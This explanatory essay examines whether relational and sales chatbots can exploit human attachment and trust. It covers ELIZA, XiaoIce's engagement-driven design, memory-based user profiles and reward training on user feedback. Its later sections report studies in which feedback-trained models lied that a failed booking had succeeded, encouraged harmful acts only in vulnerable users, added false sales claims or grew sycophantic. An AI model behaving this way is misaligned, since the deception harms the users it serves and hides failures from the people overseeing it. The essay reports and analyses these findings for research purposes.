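# Persuasive and relational chatbots: whether machines can exploit human attachment and trust at scale

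## Relational chatbots and the claim of unlimited machine attention

A relational chatbot is a conversational program designed to build or maintain a continuing relationship with its user. Shops use some of these programs to serve customers. An online shoe shop's chatbot, for example, may greet a customer by name, ask how last spring's running shoes are wearing, express sympathy about her sore knee and then suggest a new pair. Others are companion apps, such as Replika or Character.AI, which mainly offer a chatbot friend, partner or character. A user might write to one at midnight about a quarrel with her sister, and the next evening the app might ask whether the two have made up.

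The shop's chatbot and the companion app hold similar conversations with her, although the shop sells shoes and the app sells the conversation itself. Each program draws on what she told it earlier and writes as if it cared about the knee or the sister, at whatever hour she likes. Each also has an operator, the company or person who deploys the chatbot and sets its aims, and the operator gains when she buys something or comes back. Julia Bossmann, a graduate in neuroscience and psychology, described the worry in the World Economic Forum's *Top 9 ethical issues in artificial intelligence* (2016): people have limited attention and kindness to give one another, while bots have almost no such limit. Evidence is needed to judge whether that difference lets operators exploit people's attachment and trust on a large scale, and some of the relevant evidence predates companion apps by half a century.

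### From ELIZA to companion apps

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that could hold a typed conversation with no information about its subject. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and tried that keyword's templates until one fitted. One template turned "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH was. If the program found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or a reply it had prepared from an earlier sentence.

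Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. By making that assumption, the patient preserves what Weizenbaum called "his sense of being heard and understood".

A year later, Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the story that made the program famous. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding. This is a single anecdote, and she may only have wanted to keep private matters from her employer, but even then she was typing something private into a machine.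 The same paper reports that the illusion was fragile. Weizenbaum told people to play the part of a patient, and the replies quickly got worse when they stopped. The paper also says that a principal aim of the program was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing its misunderstandings. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes his later claim of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but the secretary's request is far from enough to prove it.

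In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass turned such observations into a theory, Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other. The experiments behind it covered topics including politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotyping. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* notes that participants behaved this way even though they were fully aware they were dealing with a computer. In the 1994 politeness study, a desktop computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to the computer that had taught them.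 Reeves and Nass later concluded that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that thirty years of computing would not change that response.

Thirty years of computing may nevertheless have changed the effect. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness study with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both rooms. She argues that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off. She also allows that people today may assume all computers share their data, and so might have been polite in both rooms. Either way, the replication is much larger than the original and makes the phrase "all people automatically" very hard to defend.

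How much this matters for chatbots depends on why the effect vanished. The experimenters had stripped their computer of nearly every human touch, and it never called itself "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep responding socially to chatbots, partly because chatbots are still new and partly because they give far richer social cues than a desktop did. If novelty drives the response, it will fade as people grow used to chatbots, whereas if the cues drive it, it will strengthen as chatbots improve. In support of novelty, Heyselaar cites a three-week study of a chatbot friend in which ratings of intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) gives some support for the cues, reporting that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when the politeness serves none of its usual social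 functions.

Programs such as Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard's exercise coach and Microsoft's XiaoIce came after ELIZA. Today's companion apps and sales assistants, which many people use for company as well as for errands, mostly run on large language models. A language model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text to predict the next word (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Its developers then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. Finally, the operator writes instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally never sees. These may give the chatbot a name and a cheerful manner, or a list of products to mention.

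### Bossmann's argument and its evidence

Bossmann discussed relational bots as one of the nine issues in her article. She wrote that bots are getting better at modelling human conversation and relationships, and that people will soon deal with them as if they were human, "whether in customer service or sales". Bots would then have an advantage over humans because they "can channel virtually unlimited resources into building relationships". She added that software already knows how to capture attention. Publishers use A/B testing to show readers different click-bait headlines and keep the one that draws more clicks, and game makers use similar methods. Bossmann thought the same power could nudge people toward better behaviour, but could do harm in the wrong hands.

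Her one piece of evidence about conversation was Eugene Goostman, a program she said had won the "Turing Challenge" in 2015 by fooling more than half of its human raters. The date and the share are both wrong. The organisers' announcement, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), reports that the event took place at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014 and that the program fooled 33% of the judges, ten out of thirty, in five-minute chats. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy, and its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that the age made it reasonable for the character not to know everything. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that experts rejected the claim that the program had passed.

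The pass mark was doubtful too. The organisers counted anything above 30% as success, which echoes Alan Turing's remark that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test.

Language models have since passed for human, as Bossmann thought Goostman had. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which questioners chatted with a person and a machine side by side. They picked GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced, as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a human character, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

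So the correction only slightly weakens her argument. But the Turing test was never quite the right evidence for it, because the test measures whether people mistake a machine for a person, and people can bond with a machine without making that mistake. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a program, and so does someone who pays for an app that calls itself an AI companion. Passing as human matters a great deal to a swindler but may not matter at all to the operator of a companion app.

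What Bossmann's warning does require is four separate things:

1. People respond socially to machines, enough to form bonds with them or to rely on them.
2. Machine attention is cheap, so an operator can give every user more of it than any employee or friend could.
3. Operators can turn the response into something they value, such as money, time, beliefs or personal data.
4. People cannot easily notice this, or cannot easily resist it when they do.

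Bossmann simply asserts that machine attention is cheap, and her evidence that people respond socially to machines is the chatbot Goostman. Her only support for the claims that someone profits from this response and that people fail to notice is a comparison with headlines and games. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence. For example, a man who confides in a companion app every night is responding to it socially, but that doesn't show that anyone has taken anything from him.

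The best evidence on such questions comes from randomized trials. Researchers randomly assign people to a warm chatbot or a plain one, so that the groups differ on average only in which chatbot they used, and then compare what people in each group do. A trial is preregistered if the researchers file their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to search afterwards for a comparison that came out well. Results are often given in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 20% of customers buy after talking to the plain chatbot and 26% after talking to the warm one, the effect is 6 percentage points, which is a 30% increase in the purchase rate.

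### Attachment, trust and manipulation

Attachment is an emotional bond. Attached people seek contact, feel understood and suffer when separated. Dependence is continued wanting or use that no longer follows enjoyment or benefit, or that displaces other parts of life. A widower who has been attached to a companion app for years is not dependent on it if he still enjoys it and sees his friends as often as before. Trust is the willingness to rely on another's goodwill or competence without checking. A shoe shop's customer may trust its chat window without feeling any bond with it.

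Persuasion is changing what someone believes or chooses through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgement, often by staying hidden. Exploitation is using a person's attachment or trust for the operator's gain and against the person's interests. It need not involve manipulation. For example, an operator exploits its users' attachment if it openly triples the price of a companion chatbot, knowing that they cannot bear to lose it.

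Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, hold that it does. They reserve "persuasion" for openly offering reasons or incentives, which leaves the choice with the other person. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but its victim still understands what is happening. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or in a way that undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. Manipulators can do this through deception, which plants false beliefs, but they can also use true statements. In one of their examples, friends post articles about the calories in alcohol for a person to find, and she reads them and stays sober. The articles were true and she agreed that she ought not to spend the evening drinking, yet on this account her friends manipulated her.

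The main objection comes from cases that seem manipulative even though the influence is obvious, such as a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes the guilt trip either cannot resist it, and is coerced, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. With a chatbot, much may remain hidden even when the plea is obvious. A user who reads that her companion will be lonely without her can see the appeal to guilt, but she may not know that the operator kept that line because it stopped earlier users from logging off.

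An honest-looking sale is a harder case for the account. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot, in a tone of sincere concern, recommends an insole for the sore knee. Its claims about the insole are true, and the customer needs one. If the chatbot plainly belongs to the shop, this looks like persuasion. She can assume the shop hopes to sell her something, as she would with any shop assistant, and discount the concern accordingly. Susser and colleagues treat graphic warnings on cigarette packets the same way, because people roughly understand why the warnings are there.

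If the insole's manufacturer has secretly paid for the recommendation, the customer would rightly feel manipulated, even though every word is still true and the insole still helps. Susser and colleagues conclude the same about the public in a variant of the cigarette warnings example, in which an alcohol lobby has bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers will turn to drink. The sale is still manipulative if the customer is relieved when her knee stops hurting, although her relief does count against calling it exploitation, unless she paid more than she would have for an equally good insole.

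The account is harder to apply when nobody planned the influence. Training that rewards sales might lead a chatbot to mention the knee just before the price because that order sold more insoles, and no one at the shop might know. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden, so strictly speaking nobody has manipulated the customer, though her position is the same as if someone had. But they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and a shop that rewards a chatbot only for sales and never checks how it makes them is arguably following one. This places responsibility on the operator for its choices, probably rightly, without requiring anyone to decide whether a program can intend anything. It does not settle what the customer may reasonably assume, since people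 have had far less time to learn what to expect of a program that remembers their knee than of a salesman on commission.

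## How a chatbot keeps track of a customer or companion

The shoe shop's chatbot can ask about a customer's knee only because the system behind it stored a note about the knee last spring and retrieved it when she came back. A companion app asks after a quarrel with a sister in the same way. Every message starts a loop of six steps:

1. The message arrives.
2. The system infers what the person needs, what mood she is in and how well she and the chatbot are acquainted.
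3. It retrieves what it has stored about her, along with any product data that bear on the message.
4. It chooses a move, such as asking a question, offering sympathy or showing her a pair of shoes.
5. It writes the reply.
6. It updates the record.

*Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) sets out the usual mathematics for tracking a person and choosing replies, a partially observable Markov decision process. The person's state *s* includes what she wants, how she feels about it, and whether she regards the chatbot as a stranger or a friend. The system has no direct access to *s*, so it takes her message as an observation *o* and adds the information to a record *m*. A policy π then determines the chatbot's next move *a* based on the record, so *a* = π(*m*). Each move receives a reward, a number for how well it served the operator's aim, and developers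 look for the policy that yields the most reward.

In the full version, the record holds a probability *b*(*s*) for each state the person might be in, because, as *Conversational Agents* (2022) explains, a system cannot be certain of a user's goal. A new message changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*) ∝ P(*o* | *s*) × *b*(*s*)

When a customer sends a message, the system raises the probability of the explanations that make that message more likely. If her state may have changed since her last message, the system allows for that first. Suppose she asks for plain black shoes by Friday. From past orders, the system puts the chance that she is shopping for work at 70%, for a party at 20% and for a funeral at 10%. If one in ten people shopping for work or a party would write such a message, and six in ten people shopping for a funeral would, the new probabilities are 47%, 13% and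 40%. Work is still the best guess, but a chatbot that acts on it and asks about her office has a 40% chance of asking someone shopping for a funeral.

*Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management* (2019) divides a recommendation program's record into the conversation history and an estimate of what the user wants. The program can keep an exact history by logging what it has shown and asked, but its estimate may still be wrong.

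### Laura, the scripted coach

*Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) describes Laura, an animated woman who coached users on exercise through thirty scripted conversations, one for each day of a month. Users answered by choosing phrases from a menu, so the system had no need to interpret free text. A script could save an answer in a database and check it later. If a user said she liked to exercise with a friend, for example, Laura could ask about that in a later conversation.

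The designers also fixed the policy in advance. They defined the stage of the relationship as the session number and phased in small talk, humour and sympathy over the first seven sessions, because the bond between therapist and client is thought to level off at about that point. An earlier system, an animated estate agent called REA, estimated closeness during the conversation. It kept scores for how much it and the buyer had told each other, how personal that information was, and how like-minded they were. Before asking a threatening question, such as one about the buyer's finances, it compared the threat with the scores and made small talk if they were too low. In a test with 31 people, in which a hidden experimenter operated REA, small talk raised trust among extroverts but not among introverts.

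Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to the friendly Laura, a version of Laura without the relationship-building, or no coach. They measured the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire that includes a scale for the bond, or how much the two parties like and trust each other. They added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement about mutual understanding so that people could answer honestly about a machine. On day 27, the bond averaged 4.64 out of 7 with the friendly Laura and 4.33 with the plain one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected.

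The two groups differed more in how they said goodbye. At the last session, 69% of the friendly Laura's users chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", against 35% of the plain version's users, although clicking the sentimental option took no extra effort. The friendly version's users exercised no more than the plain version's. Most of those interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, and a few said this hurt their motivation. Even so, three people who had used the friendly version, which relied on only a database and scripts, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

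### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion that people could write to about anything, so its system did have to guess. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, report that it had reached 660 million users by 2018. Its empathy module turned each message into a bundle of four parts, (*Q*c, *C*, *e*Q, *e*R):

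- *Q*c is the message rewritten so that it makes sense alone, with "him" replaced by a singer's name, for example.
- *C* is the conversation so far.
- *e*Q describes the user: topic, intention, mood and opinion, plus a stored profile with age, gender, interests, occupation and personality.
- *e*R describes the reply the system should give, in the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl.

Zhou and colleagues call this bundle the state and write it as *s*, which stands for the person in the notation above. Using the same letter is convenient, but it equates the user with the classifiers' output. If the classifiers label a tired man sad, every later step uses that label.

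A dialogue manager then applied the policy, *a* = π(*s*), at two levels. The upper level chose between general chat and about 230 skills, such as weather reports and counting sheep. A message expressing extremely negative feeling could trigger a comforting skill, which ran in more than 50 million sessions. When a user's answers became bland ("OK", "I see"), a topic manager could change the subject. Within general chat, the lower level collected and ranked candidate replies, including up to 400 from a database of past conversations.

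The policy is clearest in the ranking. Human labellers had graded sample replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they were likely to keep it going, and 2 if they were likely to drive it forward. When a user had a stomach ache, a reply asking about drinking hot water got a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got a 2.

This suited Microsoft's target for the whole system, the expected number of conversation turns per session. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) says that a longer engaging conversation typically counted as a better one. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns, against 9 for conversations between people in Microsoft's own user study. Zhou and colleagues knew that a program can inflate the count by asking pointless questions, so they averaged over one to six months, reasoning that bored users would stop coming back. This guards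 against dullness, but it cannot distinguish a user who keeps talking because the conversations help from one who keeps talking because he has nobody else. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a single session of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours and treats such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives.

The same user model could also be used to sell products. The Japanese version of XiaoIce sent users grocery coupons when it detected a need during the conversation. Zhou and colleagues report a much higher conversion rate than coupon markets or advertising campaigns achieved, though they give no figures. They also write that developers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine, but in their sample conversation, a user asks XiaoIce whether it is human and it replies, "you'll know it after chatting with me more".

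### Language models with a memory and tools

Current systems replace most of these parts with ordinary text. A language model retains nothing between conversations by itself, so the operator's software inserts the record into the instructions the model reads before it answers. The policy is then whatever the model writes based on its training and those instructions.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day and later showed its 22 users what it had stored about them. At the start of each session, one model spent 30 to 40 seconds processing the whole chat history, then wrote a profile of the user, advice on how to talk to them, a list of memories and a set of goals for the conversation. A second, faster model received all this with every message and wrote the replies. One woman's memories included her dislike of the coffee she drank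 every day, which she called a "liquid responsibility", and a goal for her next session was to explore what the ritual meant to her. Another user's file described a deep-seated guilt about accepting kindness and included advice to gently challenge it. A company selling gifts could also use that entry. Such a profile also omits probabilities, so guilt that a cautious system might have considered 60% likely appears as fact.

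During the chats, half of the 22 participants had felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda. Yun and colleagues report that seeing the files changed how all of them viewed it. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works.

To sell, the model also needs to act on the shop's systems. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes an agent that the author's company sells and has tested on 100 websites. Its instructions list the offers it may make, the tone to take and the cases to pass to a person. The model can call tools, which are commands that the shop's software carries out, to search the catalogue, check availability, put an item in the cart, save a possible customer's contact details ("lead capture") or hand the conversation to a human. The software refreshes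 the catalogue data every 24 hours. Before the customer sees a reply, a filter checks any prices, discounts and policy statements against the shop's data.

### A shopper mentions a funeral

Suppose the shoe shop combines a memory like Day's with tools like these. When the customer returns, the record lists her size, her sore knee, last spring's running shoes and the plain black flats she bought two years ago.

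In her first message, she asks for plain black shoes by Friday. The chatbot searches the catalogue and shows her two pairs that would arrive on Thursday, one for £60 and one for £110. In her second message, she says they are for her father's funeral. The system stores the death and the date and marks her mood as sad, and the chatbot offers its condolences. In her third, she writes that she will be standing all day and that her knee still hurts, so the system updates its note from spring. In her fourth, she remembers that her father used to tell her never to buy cheap shoes, and the system records that too. In her fifth, she writes that she can't think straight and asks the chatbot to choose. It suggests a pair, but in her sixth message she decides to leave it until tomorrow.

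Nothing in the record determines what the chatbot does with these facts:

| Stored fact | Used for care | Used for a sale | Used for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funeral is on Friday | Give the order deadline once, then let her go | Show only pairs that will arrive in time | Bring up the deadline whenever she hesitates |
| Her knee hurts when she stands | Recommend the better-cushioned pair, even if it is the cheaper one | Suggest an insole as well | Tell her she may be limping at the graveside |
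| Her father disliked cheap shoes | Leave it alone | Mention that the £110 pair will last for years | Remark that he would have wanted her to have the better pair |
| She asked the chatbot to choose | Choose the £60 pair if it will do, and explain why | Choose a suitable pair and offer to put it in the cart | Put the £110 pair in the cart, since she has stopped checking |

Caring for the customer and selling to her largely involve the same actions here, because she needs comfortable shoes by Friday and the shop has some. Pressuring her doesn't require lying either, since the deadline is real and her father may well have wanted her to have the better pair. A filter like the one Tannenbaum describes would allow the remark about her father because it contains no price, discount or policy to check. In the notation above, *m* is the same in all three columns and only π differs.

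A companion app with XiaoIce's target would have different incentives. It could use the remark about cheap shoes to ask her more about her father, which might comfort her or might only keep her up until two in the morning. She might welcome the questions. One of Day's users told it that their mother had cancer and found its replies very empathetic. The user noticed that Day guessed at what they were feeling, which the user also does when trying to understand someone.

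After the sixth message, the system has to select what to keep. If it keeps only "black shoes, Friday", it may ask her next week whether she had a good time, because it has no record that Friday was the funeral. If it keeps everything, it could bring up her father's saying the next time she hesitates over a price. A considerate designer might have it store her shoe size and the detail about her knee, keep the funeral just long enough to avoid a cheerful question about it, and delete the rest.

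### Where the loop goes wrong

Wrong inferences are hard for users to correct because they usually don't see the record. One user asked Day to call her partner "partner", but it kept writing "boyfriend", explaining that "partner" felt too formal. A correction like hers can fail because the system never stores it or because the model that writes the replies has it but doesn't apply it, and the user can't tell which happened.

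Losing memories is a more ordinary failure. Software that summarizes each conversation, and then summarizes the summaries, loses some detail every time, and no one can be sure in advance that it will keep the important ones, such as a customer's mention of a funeral. Product data can also be out of date. If the catalogue updates only once a day, the chatbot may promise the customer an item that sold out that morning.

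Users may make the opposite mistake and credit the system with a memory it doesn't have. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave half the people in a four-week trial a model with summaries of their earlier conversations in its instructions. The summaries covered facts about the user, preferences, emotions and the advice the model had given. The other half got a model that started afresh each time. When asked whether the model seemed to remember them, the first group averaged 83.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the second 33.0, so people could generally tell the difference. But among people whose model had no memory, those given versions designed to be warm and personal rated them 13.2 points more personalised than others rated the cold versions. Actual memory mostly had no detectable effect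 on how people related to the model. Tone alone may therefore give users part of the impression of being known, even if the operator stores nothing.

People also mistook a fixed policy for a response to them personally. One user thought Day had learned about their reluctance to go deeper, but the version in use at the time never dug deeper with anyone. After seeing how Day worked, 11 of the 22 users became more critical of such moments, but 16 still credited it with adapting to them.

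### Having a record and caring

Even if a chatbot has a complete and accurate record of a customer, that does not mean it cares about her. A debt collector may have the date of a funeral on file without caring about the bereaved, and a neighbour who cares a great deal may forget it. If a customer wants shoes for a funeral and the shop's system shows that she bought black flats two years ago, she may not need a new pair. A shop assistant who cared about her would ask whether she still has the old ones, even though it might lose the sale. Whether the chatbot asks depends on its policy and on what the operator rewards, and storing more about her will not make it more likely to ask.

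Bickmore and Picard worried about building agents that pretend to care, but found that most of Laura's users did not mind. One said of her, "I don't know if she cared about me", and added that it had worked and that was enough. That answer is reasonable from someone whose coach was designed only to help with the user's own goal of exercising more. It would be less reassuring from a customer whose chatbot is rewarded when she spends money. She needs to know whether the system will ever put her interests before the operator's, which doesn't depend on whether a program feels anything. Microsoft built one rule into XiaoIce that puts users first. After seeing conversations that ran for many hours, its developers set a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect users' health, even though this somewhat reduced the number they were trying to raise.

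## What chatbots are rewarded for

Microsoft's developers could make XiaoIce cling to its users just by favouring replies that kept people talking. Whatever number a developer chooses as the target, training makes replies that raise it more common. If flattery raises the number, the chatbot will flatter, just as headline testing produces clickbait even if no editor asked for it.

### Three signals and one formula

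Operators can collect three kinds of signal from users. Ratings are judgments users give deliberately, such as a thumbs-up, stars or a heart. Engagement is how long, how often or how much someone uses the product, and operators usually measure it by session length or return visits. Sales signals record whether the user bought something or how much they spent.

To turn a signal into a reward, developers often compare two replies, *A* and *B*, to the same message and mark one as preferred. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

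P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log P(preferred reply beats the other), summed over all the recorded pairs. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

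The formula is the same whatever "preferred" means. With ratings, the preferred reply is the one that users or paid annotators judged better. With session length, it is the one after which the user kept writing; with return visits, the one after which she came back; and with sales, the one after which she paid. A sale counts the same whether the customer bought an insole because her knee hurts or because she felt guilty.

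An app normally sends only one reply to each message, so its logs contain few pairs of replies to the same message. Its developer can instead train the reward model to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the user returned the next day. The formula still holds if *r* is the log-odds of a yes. It then gives the probability that *A* was the reply that led to a yes, if exactly one of the two did.

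### Two replies to a lonely user

Suppose a woman writes to a companion app that nobody has called her all week. The chatbot could send a clinging reply, saying it has missed her and begging her to stay and talk. Or it could suggest that she message a friend she mentioned recently, and offer to help with the wording. The numbers that follow are invented.

She rates the clinging reply 4.6 stars out of 5 and the other 4.1. She has an 80% chance of returning the next evening after the clinging reply and a 60% chance after the other, partly because she may be out with her friend. The clinging reply raises her welfare by 2 points that evening but lowers it by 3 later, as her friends stop hearing from her. The other reply raises it by only 1 point that evening, because messaging her friend is a little awkward, but adds 2 more when they meet.

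Now suppose the app gives her the same kind of reply at every visit for 30 evenings. At those rates, she visits the clinging chatbot 24 times or the other one 18 times. The clinging reply's rating falls by 0.05 stars with each visit as the reply grows stale, while the other reply's rating stays at 4.1.

| Objective | One evening: clinging / friend | Selected | One month: clinging / friend | Selected |
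|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.6 / 4.1 | Clinging | 4.0 / 4.1 | Friend |
| Return visits | 80% / 60% | Clinging | 24 / 18 | Clinging |
| Welfare | +2 / +1 | Clinging | −24 / +54 | Friend |

On the first evening, the clinging reply scores best even on welfare, because the harm comes later. Over a month, the friend does better on welfare and average rating, but clinging still brings more return visits. It would also bring more sales if the app advertised a paid upgrade at every visit and she was equally likely to accept it each time. An operator that merely added up her ratings instead of averaging them would return to the clinging reply, which would total 97 stars to the friend's 74.

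The formula gives the scores a reward model would learn from her return visits. The chance that only the clinging reply would bring her back is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance that only the other reply would is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Of the cases where only one reply would bring her back, the clinging reply therefore accounts for 73%, which makes its score about one point higher.

If clinging annoyed her so much that her chance of returning fell below 60%, rewarding return visits would favor the friend instead. Experiments are needed to find out which happens with real users.

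### Training on real users' reactions

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system used on the app, built on a model that is tiny by today's standards. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the app sent the best one. The researchers trained different reward models to predict whether the user would keep writing, whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "try again", or both. They then tested each version on a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to a group without a reward model.

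| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| She does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on return visits, so session length and return visits are separate targets. Star ratings were less useful for prolonging conversations. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the maximum, lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so they carried little information. Irvine and colleagues took long conversations and return visits as signs that people were enjoying themselves. The trial showed that a company can train a chatbot to increase return visits, but not whether the extra visits benefited users.

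Meta tried rewarding its chatbot for good ratings from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart. Users did this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbot on live users. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7%. With a larger weight, it rose by 28%, from 0.100% to 0.128% of replies. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The paper's introduction says the method maintained helpfulness, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one.

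The chatbot became more cheerful, and it also said goodbye more often. Users had tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a farewell was an easy way to get one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This behavior was almost the opposite of the clinginess a company might have expected from a reward for affection, because training reinforced whatever happened to accompany hearts in Meta's logs.

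### Vulnerable users and false statements

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users, played by other language models. In one of their four settings, users asked for help with a booking, which then failed without their knowledge. Users voted down replies that admitted the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and voted for replies that encouraged them. Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

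Few real patients would vote like that, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users open to such influence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others proper advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed some as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, though the effect held even when the descriptions did not say so. The companion Day kept a profile that noted a user's guilt over accepting kindness, and a stored profile like that could supply the same kind of cue.

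Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to vote badly, so the experiment shows that a small minority of such users is enough to produce harmful behavior, but not how many real people would vote that way.

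Competition between sellers can have a similar effect on honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers compared two versions of each text, chose one and explained why. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and the readers' comments. They told the models to stay truthful, and used a separate model to check the pitches for false claims about the products and the statements and posts for disinformation.

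| Task | Model | Share of choices won against its untrained version | Texts with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Each row pairs a gain with the harm from the same model and training method, whereas the abstract sometimes pairs figures from different models or methods. False claims rose in five of the six rows, but mostly by about a percentage point or less. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, so success does not always require more false claims. Qwen's pitches contained more false claims although they hardly sold any better. One pitch from the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the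 product description did not mention.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that descriptions that appeal to simulated customers also appeal to real ones, at least when people are only saying what they would buy. These results all concern single texts. A chatbot that talks with customers has more ways to mislead them, but they also have more chances to ask questions.

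Training a chatbot to be warm can also make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't reward falsehoods. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on chatbot replies from real conversations, rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

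Training itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on knowledge, so an operator relying on those tests could easily miss the problem.

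Users reward warmth when they rate a chatbot's replies. Meta's reward model for predicting heart reactions gave higher scores to emotional, empathetic replies and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. An operator that trains a chatbot on such a signal may therefore make it less accurate without intending to.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

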